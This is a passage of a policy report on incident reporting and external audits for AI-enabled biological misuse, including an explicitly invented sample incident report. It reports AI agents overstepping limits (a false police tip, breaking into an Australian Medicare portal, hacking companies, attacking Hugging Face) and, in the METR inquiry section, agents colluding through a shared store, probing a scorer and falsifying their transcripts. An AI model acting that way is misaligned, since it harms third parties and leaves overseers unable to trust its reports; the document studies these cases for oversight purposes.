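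California and New York can also accept a federal standard in place of their own reporting rules. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer may then follow the federal standard instead, and breaching it violates SB 53. New York's office can also approve federal alternatives, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become enforceable. The October practices would be a poor candidate because they leave out attacks by users, including the mass-casualty biological attacks that California's definition covers.

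## Writing, protecting and using an incident report

A developer that reports biological misuse, whether or not the law requires it, has to give the regulator enough information to act on. California's minimum (a date, a reason, a short description and a note on internal use) is too little, because the regulator also needs to know what failed and who else may be at risk. But too much biological detail could help an attacker, and a frank account of the developer's mistakes could help someone sue.

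### What to put in the report

A first notice can be brief. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) suggests that the notice describe the events leading up to the incident, its effects, and what the developer has done to limit them. The full report should add the exact model version, the safeguard that failed, the evidence of intent, the help the user received, the root cause, and who else may be exposed.

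An incident report should describe the root cause specifically enough for another company to check whether it has the same problem. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic later explained that it had told the model never to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Other developers can check their own instructions for that gap, which they couldn't do if Anthropic had said only that the model behaved unexpectedly.

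Deciding how to describe the help a user received is harder. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, recommends protecting privacy by using fixed categories instead of narrative text, with each category broad enough to contain a sufficient number of reports. By contrast, when a genetically engineered organism escapes containment, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) require the laboratory to send a narrative with a timeline, detailed enough for readers to understand what happened and its consequences.

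A report on biological misuse needs both categories and a narrative. The categories can go to many readers, but the narrative and transcripts belong in a restricted annex. Even broad categories may identify a case, because there are so few. Anthropic published only five cases from a nine-month period, so a combination such as "virus, military institute, false account" might match only one.

### A sample report

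Every detail in this example is invented. The case is at level 3 on the scale of events, which means repeated attempts with signs of harmful intent.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Initial report, 18 March. Next update due 25 March. |
| Summary | Repeated attempts to get help with a toxin, with signs of intent to harm. No evidence of physical steps. |
| Timeline | 3 March: first blocked request. 12 March: two dangerous answers get through. 16 March: account monitoring raises an alert. 17 March: investigators confirm the case. |
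| Model and access | Model M, version 4.2, through the public mobile app with standard safeguards. |
| Safeguards | Refusals and filters stopped 39 of 41 requests. The filter on answers missed two. Monitoring worked, but four days late. |
| Evidence of intent | On 14 March the user wrote about wanting to hurt former colleagues. The user also opened a second account after a warning. Against this, the user twice described the questions as research for a novel, which investigators cannot verify. |
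| Help given | Category: production. Both answers concerned general laboratory technique. A staff biologist judged them accurate but far short of a working method. No help with obtaining materials or with release. |
| Action taken | 17 March: closed both accounts, preserved the logs, notified the police and repaired the filter. |
| Root cause | A software update on 9 March switched off one of the filter's checks in the mobile app. The tests before the update covered only the website. |
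| Who else may be exposed | Anyone who used the mobile app from 9 to 17 March could have received similar answers. The search of those conversations is 60% complete, with one more case under review. The user also mentioned another company's chatbot. |
| Not yet known | The user's real name, and whether the user has materials or a laboratory. |
| Restricted annex | Transcripts and the name of the toxin, for cleared staff only. Account details have gone to the police and are not in this report. |

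The root cause is probably the most useful entry for the regulator, but a nervous company would be tempted to leave it out because it amounts to admitting that the tests were inadequate. The user's claim to be a novelist also belongs in the report. It may be a lie, but the police need to know about it before they visit someone's home. The list of unknowns lets the developer file the day after confirming the case instead of waiting for a complete account.

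### Three clocks

The timeline should give separate dates for when the incident occurred, when the developer detected it, and when the developer told someone outside. The difference matters in two cases from 2026. Both involved AI agents acting on their own, not biological risks, but their dates are unusually well documented.

Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the false tip in Philadelphia on 18 July during an automated test on randomly selected websites. The police website flagged it as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

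On 19 June local time, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

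| | Philadelphia | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| From occurrence to detection | 72 days | 54 days at most |
| From detection to notification | 9 days | 29 days at least |
| Total | 81 days | 83 days |

The two authorities waited almost equally long, but under a rule requiring a report within 15 days of discovery, Anthropic would have complied and OpenAI would not have. A third company with excellent monitoring that detected an incident after one day and reported it 16 days later would also break the rule, even though the authorities would hear about it after 17 days instead of 81.

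A deadline that runs from discovery therefore rewards poor detection. The less carefully a company looks for incidents, the later its deadline starts, and a company that never looks has nothing to report. Ortega proposes a strict limit of 24 hours from discovery but leaves open how actively developers should search for incidents. Slow detection could use up most of the time available to stop a biological plot. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip, longer than the eight weeks that novices spent in the 2025 laboratory trial.

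Counting from the date of the incident would give companies a strong reason not to search for old incidents, because any they found would automatically be late. OpenAI found the Medicare breach through such a search, a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. It would be better to keep the deadline running from discovery, require all three dates in the report, and set a separate minimum standard for monitoring. Companies should not face a late-reporting penalty for old incidents they find through an honest search and report promptly.

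Better detection can shorten the process. OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, which allowed it to alert the state of New South Wales to a later breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told the Australian inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He conceded that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). For much the same reason, Wei and Heim (introduced below) suggest phased reporting for severe incidents, in which the company files a short notice soon after discovery and adds the results of its investigation later.

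Delays can continue after notification. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 am in an inbox for tips from the public, and Services Australia's security staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and rated its impact as low. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until 19 September, nine days after the email.

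### Seven design choices

A reporting system determines who receives such an email and what they do with it. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, identify seven design choices and apply them to nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They left biosecurity out of their case studies, so the last column below applies their framework to biology and does not report their findings.

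| Choice | Options | What speaks for each in biology |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Companies are more open when the aim is learning. Accountability matters when a developer knew about a gap and left it open. |
| Who sends and receives reports | Companies, employees, users or outsiders; regulators or other bodies | Only the developer has the full conversations, but outside testers find flaws and DNA suppliers see orders. A regulator can order repairs, while a body without that power may get franker reports. |
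| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | A jailbreak is a security failure that can lead to physical harm, so one form should cover both. Scientists whom a developer wrongly reports to the police need a separate complaints route. |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazards, situations, near misses or harm | Harm is too rare to be the main source of lessons. Minor hazards, such as small filter faults, are so common that periodic summaries are enough. |
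| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | A duty suits confirmed attempts, where silence could cost lives. Voluntary reports suit doubtful cases and smaller flaws. |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Investigators may need a company's logs, so its reports should be confidential but not anonymous. Employees who fear reprisals should be able to stay anonymous. |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Sharing helps other developers close the same gap. Publication allows public scrutiny but may teach attackers. An audit or order makes sense when a failure recurs. |

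The choice of goal affects most of the other choices. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems seldom pursue both learning and accountability, because a company that expects a fine is less likely to volunteer its mistakes. Reporting on biological risks needs to serve both goals, which is a reason for having two channels. Developers would have to report confirmed attempts and serious safeguard failures to a regulator. They could report other near misses voluntarily to a body that has no power to punish them.

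More reporting channels also create more confusion. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center avoids this by serving as a single point of contact for reports on everything from pollution to railway accidents and passing each one to the right agency. AI developers could also report through a single point of contact, with legal protection depending on the kind of report they file.

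### Learning from near misses

No AI-enabled biological attack is publicly known, so near misses are almost the only real events biosecurity teams can learn from. Other industries have plenty of accidents to study, but even there near misses are far more common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and under 1% caused major harm.

Nuclear plants report the failure of a backup even when nothing else has gone wrong. In 2024, a US utility notified the regulator because a secondary containment facility had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. Similarly, under the NIH rule, laboratories must report an escaped organism even if it came nowhere near making anyone ill. A universal jailbreak in biology is a close parallel, because it removes a layer of protection even if no attacker has used it yet.

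Ortega would build this principle into the definition of an AI incident. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would be an incident. If the developer had claimed that its filters stop novices from getting help with toxins, the two answers in the sample report would qualify even if no one was hurt.

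Ortega acknowledges that the definition lets a developer report fewer incidents by making fewer claims. One remedy he mentions is for a government body to review the argument before release and require at least some broad claims. A developer could not easily leave out a broad claim such as "this model poses no unacceptable biological risk", but staff would find it hard to apply because they would have to judge whether a single bad answer weakened it.

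One way to check whether a government takes near misses seriously is to look at its records. The criteria in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) include explicit coverage of near misses, formal arrangements for passing information on, and published records since 2024 of real incidents that officials received or handled. The last criterion is the hardest to meet with written procedures alone, since a form on a website does not show that anyone reads the submissions.

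### Recipients, cleared staff and secure channels

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that both developers and governments need a detailed understanding of AI risks, with support from independent experts. For a biological incident, each group needs different parts of the report. The regulator needs nearly everything except the user's identity, which the police need. Other developers need to know about the flaw and how to fix it. An outside biologist assessing the danger needs to see the model's answers but not the user's name.

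Whoever reads the restricted annex for the government needs a security clearance and enough knowledge of biology to tell whether a model's answer is dangerous or only sounds alarming. Few people have both, so the regulator should arrange for qualified readers to be on call before the first report arrives. The main form should also make sense without the annex, so that a duty officer without clearance can decide whether a report that arrives overnight needs an immediate response.

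The Australian case shows why an inbox for public tips is a poor place to send an urgent notice, and a worse place to send a transcript about toxins. Ortega recommends named contacts on both sides and a phone line or monitored address that works around the clock, as nuclear and aviation authorities already have. The first call about a biological case does not need to include technical detail. The developer can then send the annex through an encrypted system that both sides have already tested. The recipient should limit who can open it and log who does, because a collection of successful misuse attempts would be useful to an attacker.

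### Warning other developers

A banned user can move to another company's model, as the group in one of Anthropic's five cases did when Claude refused its request. Developers could make this harder by warning each other. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to share information on national security and public safety risks, including biological ones. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists three categories of information covered by the agreement: vulnerabilities, threats involving unauthorised access to or manipulation of models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

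The broken filter in the sample report would fit the category of vulnerabilities. The user is harder to categorize, because someone who jailbreaks a model is manipulating it, but someone who asks plain questions about a toxin and states a wish to hurt people may not be. The agreement might therefore cover the less dangerous of these two users and leave out the other. It is also unclear how much the members use the agreement, since the Future of Life Institute found few details about its implementation.

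Developers also have legal reasons to hesitate to share incident information. Sharing with competitors may raise antitrust concerns, and a company that names a user could breach its contract or be sued if the accusation is wrong. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a dedicated centre for the AI industry, with membership rules and safe harbours for sharing in good faith. Most warnings could leave out the user's name, because other developers mainly need to know the pattern of requests and the fix. Developers should pass names through the police, who can judge whether the evidence justifies sharing them.

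Some warnings concern what a model can do rather than what a user has done. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system for reporting these, loosely based on how security researchers disclose software flaws. "Finders", such as developers or outside testers, report a dangerous capability to a government coordinator. The coordinator passes important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can prepare countermeasures before the information becomes public. One of the paper's two worked examples is an open-source biological design tool that has become meaningfully better at designing pathogens.

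The approach suits biology in that public health agencies need time to prepare. But a new vaccine or diagnostic test takes far longer to develop than a software fix, which is often ready within days, and nobody can recall an open-source tool once people have copied it. The plan also relied on a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, so its coordinator would need a new legal basis. O'Brien and colleagues had already asked Congress to appoint a coordinator.

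### Could a candid report be used against its author?

The main objection to these reports is that a company would be writing evidence that could be used against it. In the sample report, the developer admits that it released an update without testing the mobile app. If the user later poisoned someone, the victim's lawyers could quote that admission as proof of negligence. A sensible legal department would therefore want to delay the report, leave out the root cause, or discourage staff from investigating it.

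Experience elsewhere supports the objection. Wei and Heim note that individuals and companies commonly cite legal uncertainty and fear of liability as reasons for not reporting, and that firms afraid of litigation may deliberately keep fewer records. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. AI companies already face lawsuits over incidents. According to The Pulse of NH, a nonprofit sued OpenAI after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the suit relies on anything the company itself reported. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

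A company that cared only about cost would report when

R < q × S

where R is the expected legal cost of a candid report, q is the probability that the incident would come out anyway, and S is what the company would pay for having concealed it. Suppose R is $5 million, q is 10%, and S is $1 million, the maximum fine in California. Then q × S is only $100,000, so silence is far cheaper. Even certain discovery would not change the decision. These numbers are invented apart from the fine, and real companies also care about their reputation and about preventing harm. The formula still helps to compare the three usual replies, because confidentiality and immunity reduce R while penalties increase S.

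#### Confidentiality

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System is the best-known example. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines, and NASA removes identifying details from them. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has revealed safety information that was not available from other sources.

This success may not carry over to AI. Aviation has so many pilots and flights that an anonymous report could come from almost anyone. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and a description of a safeguard may be enough to identify its owner. *Beyond Predictable Paths* links under-reporting to another problem, companies' fear of exposing intellectual property. It cites the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system for verifying compliance, as an example.

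Confidentiality is also weaker than it looks. California's public records exemption stops journalists from getting a report from the state, but it doesn't necessarily stop a court from ordering the company to hand over its own copy.

Officials can also use secrecy to avoid embarrassment. After the Medicare breach, a security manager at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. The public learned about these exchanges only because a senator asked for the documents. A confidential system should therefore publish regular totals and, once the flaw is repaired, a short account of each serious case.

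#### Limited immunity

US aviation gives people who report incidents legal protection as well as confidentiality. With some exceptions, the Federal Aviation Administration cannot use reports to NASA as a basis for enforcement. Protection can also exist alongside a duty to report, as it does in the EU's aviation rules. Regulation 376/2014 combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with the removal of identifying details and a "just culture", which spares people who make honest mistakes but not those who act recklessly.

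Protection does not always persuade companies to take part. The US rail regulator copied the aviation system and had NASA run its version too, but only 23 of 800 railway companies joined, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing, because they compete so fiercely. Some of aviation's voluntary programmes also depend on trade unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

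Immunity would go too far if a developer could ignore a broken biology filter for months and escape responsibility by describing it in a report. The protection should cover the company's written analysis, but courts should still be able to examine the underlying facts. In the sample case, the victim's lawyers could not quote the root cause entry, but they could still obtain the software records and question the engineers. The protection should also lapse if the company knowingly files a false report or leaves a known fault unrepaired.

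A laboratory handling dangerous pathogens must notify the NIH within 24 hours when an organism escapes containment, whoever was at fault. The duty depends on a physical event, so the laboratory can report an escape without admitting carelessness. AI rules could likewise require a notice whenever a filter fails across many accounts, and leave the question of blame until later. Laboratories may not always comply with the NIH rule, since a small spill is easy to hide.

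#### Penalties for silence

Europe's data protection law is a mature example. It sets a 72-hour deadline, names the authority that must receive the notice, and punishes companies that fail to send one (*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). Some evidence suggests that such duties change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that mandatory reporting of cyber incidents to US state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because firms took more care.

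The same study shows how companies use exceptions. Some state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies did not report these breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. California's exception for publicly available information could become a similar loophole in biology.

A penalty for failing to report an incident also has little effect if nobody can discover the failure. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Conversations about pathogens are even harder for outsiders to detect because they leave no trace on other organisations' servers. Whistleblower protections and police investigations that recover a suspect's chat history both make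 exposure more likely.

The larger the fine for hiding an incident, the less protection companies need in order to report it. If a developer with a turnover of €50 billion faced the EU's maximum fine of €1.5 billion and a 10% chance of discovery, the expected penalty would be €150 million, far more than the hypothetical $5 million cost of reporting candidly. With the same chance of discovery, California would need a fine of more than $50 million to outweigh that cost. If the state keeps its limit of $1 million, it will have to rely much more on protecting the report.

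The most workable arrangement is to treat the two parts of a report differently. The first notice would be mandatory and contain only facts, with heavy penalties for failing to file it or for lying in it. It would contain little that a court could not obtain from the company's logs. The root cause analysis would follow later and could not be used as evidence against the company. Developers would still have some reason to write the analysis cautiously, because it could show a plaintiff's lawyers where to look, but they would no longer have a good excuse for delaying the notice.

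## External audits, and how the three tools work together

A regulator that receives an incident report has only the developer's account of the dates, root cause and fix, and it doesn't learn about incidents the developer never reported. An external auditor can check that account and look for unreported incidents. To do this, the auditor needs access to the company's records, biologists who can interpret them, and enough independence to report unfavorable findings.

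### What an auditor would do

The auditor would first rerun several of the tests behind the developer's threshold decision, chosen without notice, on both the released and helpful-only versions of the model. A different score doesn't prove that the developer misreported anything, because test settings also affect scores. Web search access alone changed one of GPT-6 Astra's results by more than two points. The auditor should therefore reproduce the developer's settings exactly before changing any of them.

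Next, the auditor compares the published red-team results with a full list of the tests the developer ran. If the developer ran twelve and published nine, it may have had good reasons to leave out three, but those reasons are more convincing if someone wrote them down before seeing the scores. The auditor should also ask the outside testers whether the system card reflects what they found.

Flagged conversations are harder to check because real misuse is so rare. In the earlier invented example, a developer handled 10 million biology conversations a week, 10 of them malicious. Suppose an auditor draws 300 records at random from a year of that developer's files:

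| Records drawn from | Share that are real misuse | Chance that the sample contains any |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations the filter never flagged | 1 in 20 million | 0.0015% |
| Flags that reviewers dismissed | about 1 in 10,000 | 3% |
| Cases that investigators dropped | about 1 in 110 | 93% |

A random sample is therefore useful only for the last group. At an hour per case, one biologist would need nearly eight weeks to read 300 cases from that group. For the earlier stages, the auditor can send test conversations from ordinary-looking accounts and see whether monitoring catches them. If the auditor sends 60 and monitoring catches them all, the true miss rate for conversations of that kind could still be as high as 5%. One or two people at the company have to know about the exercise, so that nobody reports the auditor to the police.

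The auditor checks whether incident reports are accurate by tracing each reported date and claim back to the logs. To find missing reports, the auditor starts from bans, security tickets and emergency repairs and looks for matching reports. Since few biological events are legally reportable, the auditor should also check any promises in the developer's safety framework and read the written reason for each decision not to report.

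### Access and its obstacles

| Task | Access needed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat tests | Released and helpful-only versions, questions, settings | A helpful-only model is dangerous if it leaks |
| Inspect red-team records | Every run, including discarded ones, and the testers' notes | Trade secrets and hazardous answers |
| Sample conversations | Transcripts without names, and reviewers' notes | Privacy and a shortage of biologists |
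| Check reports | Ban logs, security tickets, dated internal messages | Fear of lawsuits |

If auditors work on the company's premises, the files never leave the building, which solves part of the secrecy problem. The company can remove trade secrets from the published report, as long as the auditor may say whether anything important is missing. Hazardous details can go to a government body whose staff have security clearances.

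The shortage of biologists is harder to solve, because an auditor needs people who understand both pathogens and language models, and many of them already test models for the developers. SecureBio, for example, tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI before release. It would be well qualified to audit that model's system card, but it would be checking a document that reports its own work.

Outside testing can also cause incidents. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test conducted by an outside laboratory, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, when a newspaper asked. An audit contract should specify who must report an incident during the auditor's own tests.

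### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), an auditor may have no financial interest in the developer apart from its fee, and the fee may not depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which was written before the governor signed the bill. These rules stop the developer from directly rewarding a clean report. But the developer still hires the auditor, who may be lenient in order to get the contract again next year.

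In a stronger arrangement, the regulator would assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a fund that all large developers contribute to. Fixed terms would also help, since an auditor who can't be rehired has less reason to please the company.

Auditors who refuse payment can still face pressure from the companies they assess. The evaluation group METR takes no fee for its independent assessments, but it has acknowledged that its work relies on strong relationships with companies. Even an unpaid auditor risks losing future access if developers are free to refuse it. A legal right of access would protect such a group's independence more than a rule about fees would.

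### Which arrangements are binding, and which can stop a release

| Arrangement | Status | Who checks | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding; audit duty starts in 2028 | A private auditor hired by the developer | None through the audit |
| FRONTIER Act | A bill in Congress | Private auditors, and licensed verifiers for the biggest developers | Emergency government restrictions |
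| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Depends on the final texts | Private bodies and auditors | None in the original drafts |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | An external auditor | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary pledges | Outsiders working inside the company | None without the developer's consent |
| US and UK government institutes | Testing by agreement | Government scientists | None of their own |
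| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | A research body | It does not audit | None |

Of these, only the Illinois law clearly requires a developer to commission an audit. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks compliance with the Act and the company's internal controls, and must have technical expertise in frontier AI safety. An audit firm could have this expertise without employing anyone who can judge a virology protocol, so a developer should ask for a biologist on the team.

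Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the audit tests whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law. A company could pass by faithfully following a weak safety framework. The law also sets rules for publishing the audit report and requires an anonymous internal channel for staff concerns, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor looking for unreported incidents should read what staff have sent through that channel.

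The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would go further for the biggest companies. The most detailed account comes from an opinion newsletter, Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. Large developers would undergo annual audits of compliance with their own frameworks. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether their framework, if followed, would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, including when staff use the model internally. For biological risks, that judgment would be much more useful than a compliance audit.

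The newsletter warns that the verifiers could become a bottleneck. If only three firms qualify and each appointment takes nine months, the shortage has the same effect as a ban. To address this, the bill would have the Government Accountability Office review the market every year, but a review wouldn't increase the number of qualified biologists. Representative Josh Gottheimer thinks private audits alone are not enough and prefers mandatory government review of the most advanced models.

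The bill would let the government impose emergency restrictions when a catastrophic risk is imminent. The verifiers' main advocate, the nonprofit Fathom (2026), wants officials to be able to make companies close gaps earlier. Acting earlier is particularly important in biology, where an attack may look imminent only at the last moment. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September the bill's sponsor was still hoping for a first hearing in November. The co-sponsor's office said the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, so the Illinois audits might change before they start.

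In its original form, California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, who could then use the certificate as a defence in some lawsuits. Another California bill, AB 1405, would have created a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. Neither draft required developers to commission a biological audit. Developers should check the final texts, because amendments can change the duties and the dates.

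The other arrangements are voluntary. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 and committed to four layers of controls and audits, as Fischer and Presta report. The Accord carries no legal penalty. The same month, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company, so they can see a problem before a release, but the company can end the arrangement. The FRONTIER Act would make embedded evaluators compulsory for leading companies, and OpenAI supports that provision, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*.

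The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have more expertise than most private auditors and no commercial reason to please a developer. Britain is giving its institute another £120 million, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The new AI Biosecurity Lab will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up vaccines and treatments, according to the government text carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. It will not check developers, and it would be a poor choice as their auditor because OpenAI and Anthropic are supplying it with up to £200 million, largely in model credits.

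Governments can stop a release by other means. In the EU, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. In the United States, the Commerce Department's export controls took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, but the decision wasn't based on an audit. U.S. auditors will have the evidence but no power to stop a release, and the officials who can stop one may have no audit to rely on.

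### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face led to an unusually detailed outside inquiry. The inquiry concerned hacking, but one into a biological incident would face many of the same problems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits.

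OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on them found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 agents posted over 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

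METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to generate the correct strings, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never built such a check. The agents also experimented with falsifying their own records, and METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts.

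The investigators had good access to evidence. They read about 1,300 unredacted transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. It added a much broader set after METR pointed out that the data were incomplete. METR then tested that set by picking 100 messages at random from the message board and checking whether its data included the agents that wrote them. It found that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. An auditor of biological misuse could similarly take a random sample of banned accounts and check whether each has a case file.

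The inquiry was narrower than METR's access suggests. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, and the agreed questions left out whether the safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though METR stated that the report marks every removal important to its conclusions. METR admitted that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its editorial decisions.

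The three people could not read all the material, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model. METR found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied but could not rule this out. The other 95% of the agents were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated, so METR could not question it or reproduce its behaviour.

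A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents. In a biology investigation, such terms would be a bigger problem than the six days. After a filter failure, the regulator most needs to know whether the safeguards work now, which is one of the questions the METR inquiry excluded. The investigators would probably also need an AI model without biology filters to help them read the transcripts, just as METR needed one without cybersecurity filters.

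### One biological case through all three tools

The sample incident report described a fault in the invented Model M, whose mobile app let through two dangerous answers about a toxin. Here is the rest of that case.

In January, biologists and professional red-teamers spend 300 hours attacking Model M through its website. They find no universal jailbreak, and the filters block all 200 of their prepared requests. The true failure rate on the website could still be as high as 1.5%. Nobody repeats the test on the mobile app, because the app uses the same filters.

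**Monitoring and reporting in March.** As in the sample report, an update breaks the app's filter on 9 March, monitoring raises an alert on the 16th, and the developer repairs the filter on the 17th and files its report on the 18th. The regulator warns other developers, without naming the company, to test every app separately. One of those developers finds the same fault.

In May, the developer turns the failure into a test of 100 requests. It includes the two that got through, variations written by a biologist, and harmless questions the product should answer. The developer must run the test on the website, the app and the service for business customers before every update. The regulator writes another 50 dangerous requests and keeps them secret, so the engineers can't adjust the filter to those exact requests.

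In November, the auditor sends the 50 secret requests through ordinary accounts on each of the three services, and the filters block all of them. This is good evidence of a repair, though the failure rate on each service could still be as high as 6%. The auditor then compares the test records with the software updates. The developer has made 14 updates since May but ran the new test before only 12. The other two were urgent security fixes, and the engineers skipped the test to save time.

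The auditor also finds a message from 13 March in which an engineer noted that one of the app's filter checks had produced no results for four days. Nobody forwarded it to the biosecurity team. The developer had told the regulator that it detected the problem on 16 March. It now has to correct that date and change its procedure so that a message like this reaches someone who understands its importance.

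An annual audit alone would probably have missed the original fault, which lasted eight days. But only the audit caught the skipped tests and the engineer's message. Because nobody was injured, California, New York and the EU would not have required the March report. If the developer had kept quiet, the second company would have had no warning, and the auditor might not have known which repair to examine in November.

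### What all three tools miss

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody monitors what people ask their own copies, so there is nothing to report. An auditor can examine the developer's tests but not how people use the model. Red-teaming before release is therefore almost the only chance to find a problem, and testers should try to remove the model's safeguards, since an attacker will.

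Specialised biological models create a similar gap. Hindustan Times reports that researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used models trained on genomes to design 16 working viruses that kill bacteria, and that a relatively small model can do such work. Laws that define frontier models by training compute would probably not cover such a model. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that a general-purpose system and a biological tool may together create greater risks than either does alone. A developer that tests only its own model will miss this added risk, and the maker of the biological tool may have no duty to test anything.

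Some users leave no useful trace even on a monitored service. A patient attacker could ask one company about laboratory technique and another about equipment, never mention harm, and look like a student to both. Both companies could have excellent monitoring and honest audits and still have no reason to investigate. Sharing usage patterns between companies would help only a little, because ordinary students produce the same patterns.

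### Audits, reporting or controls outside AI

One argument for relying mainly on audits is that the first successful attack with a contagious agent could be a catastrophe, so waiting to learn from harm would be too late. Auditors can find weak safeguards before anyone exploits them. They can also check the monitoring that incident reports depend on, which a company has little reason to criticise itself. Rishi Sunak, who created the UK institute when he was prime minister, said companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026).

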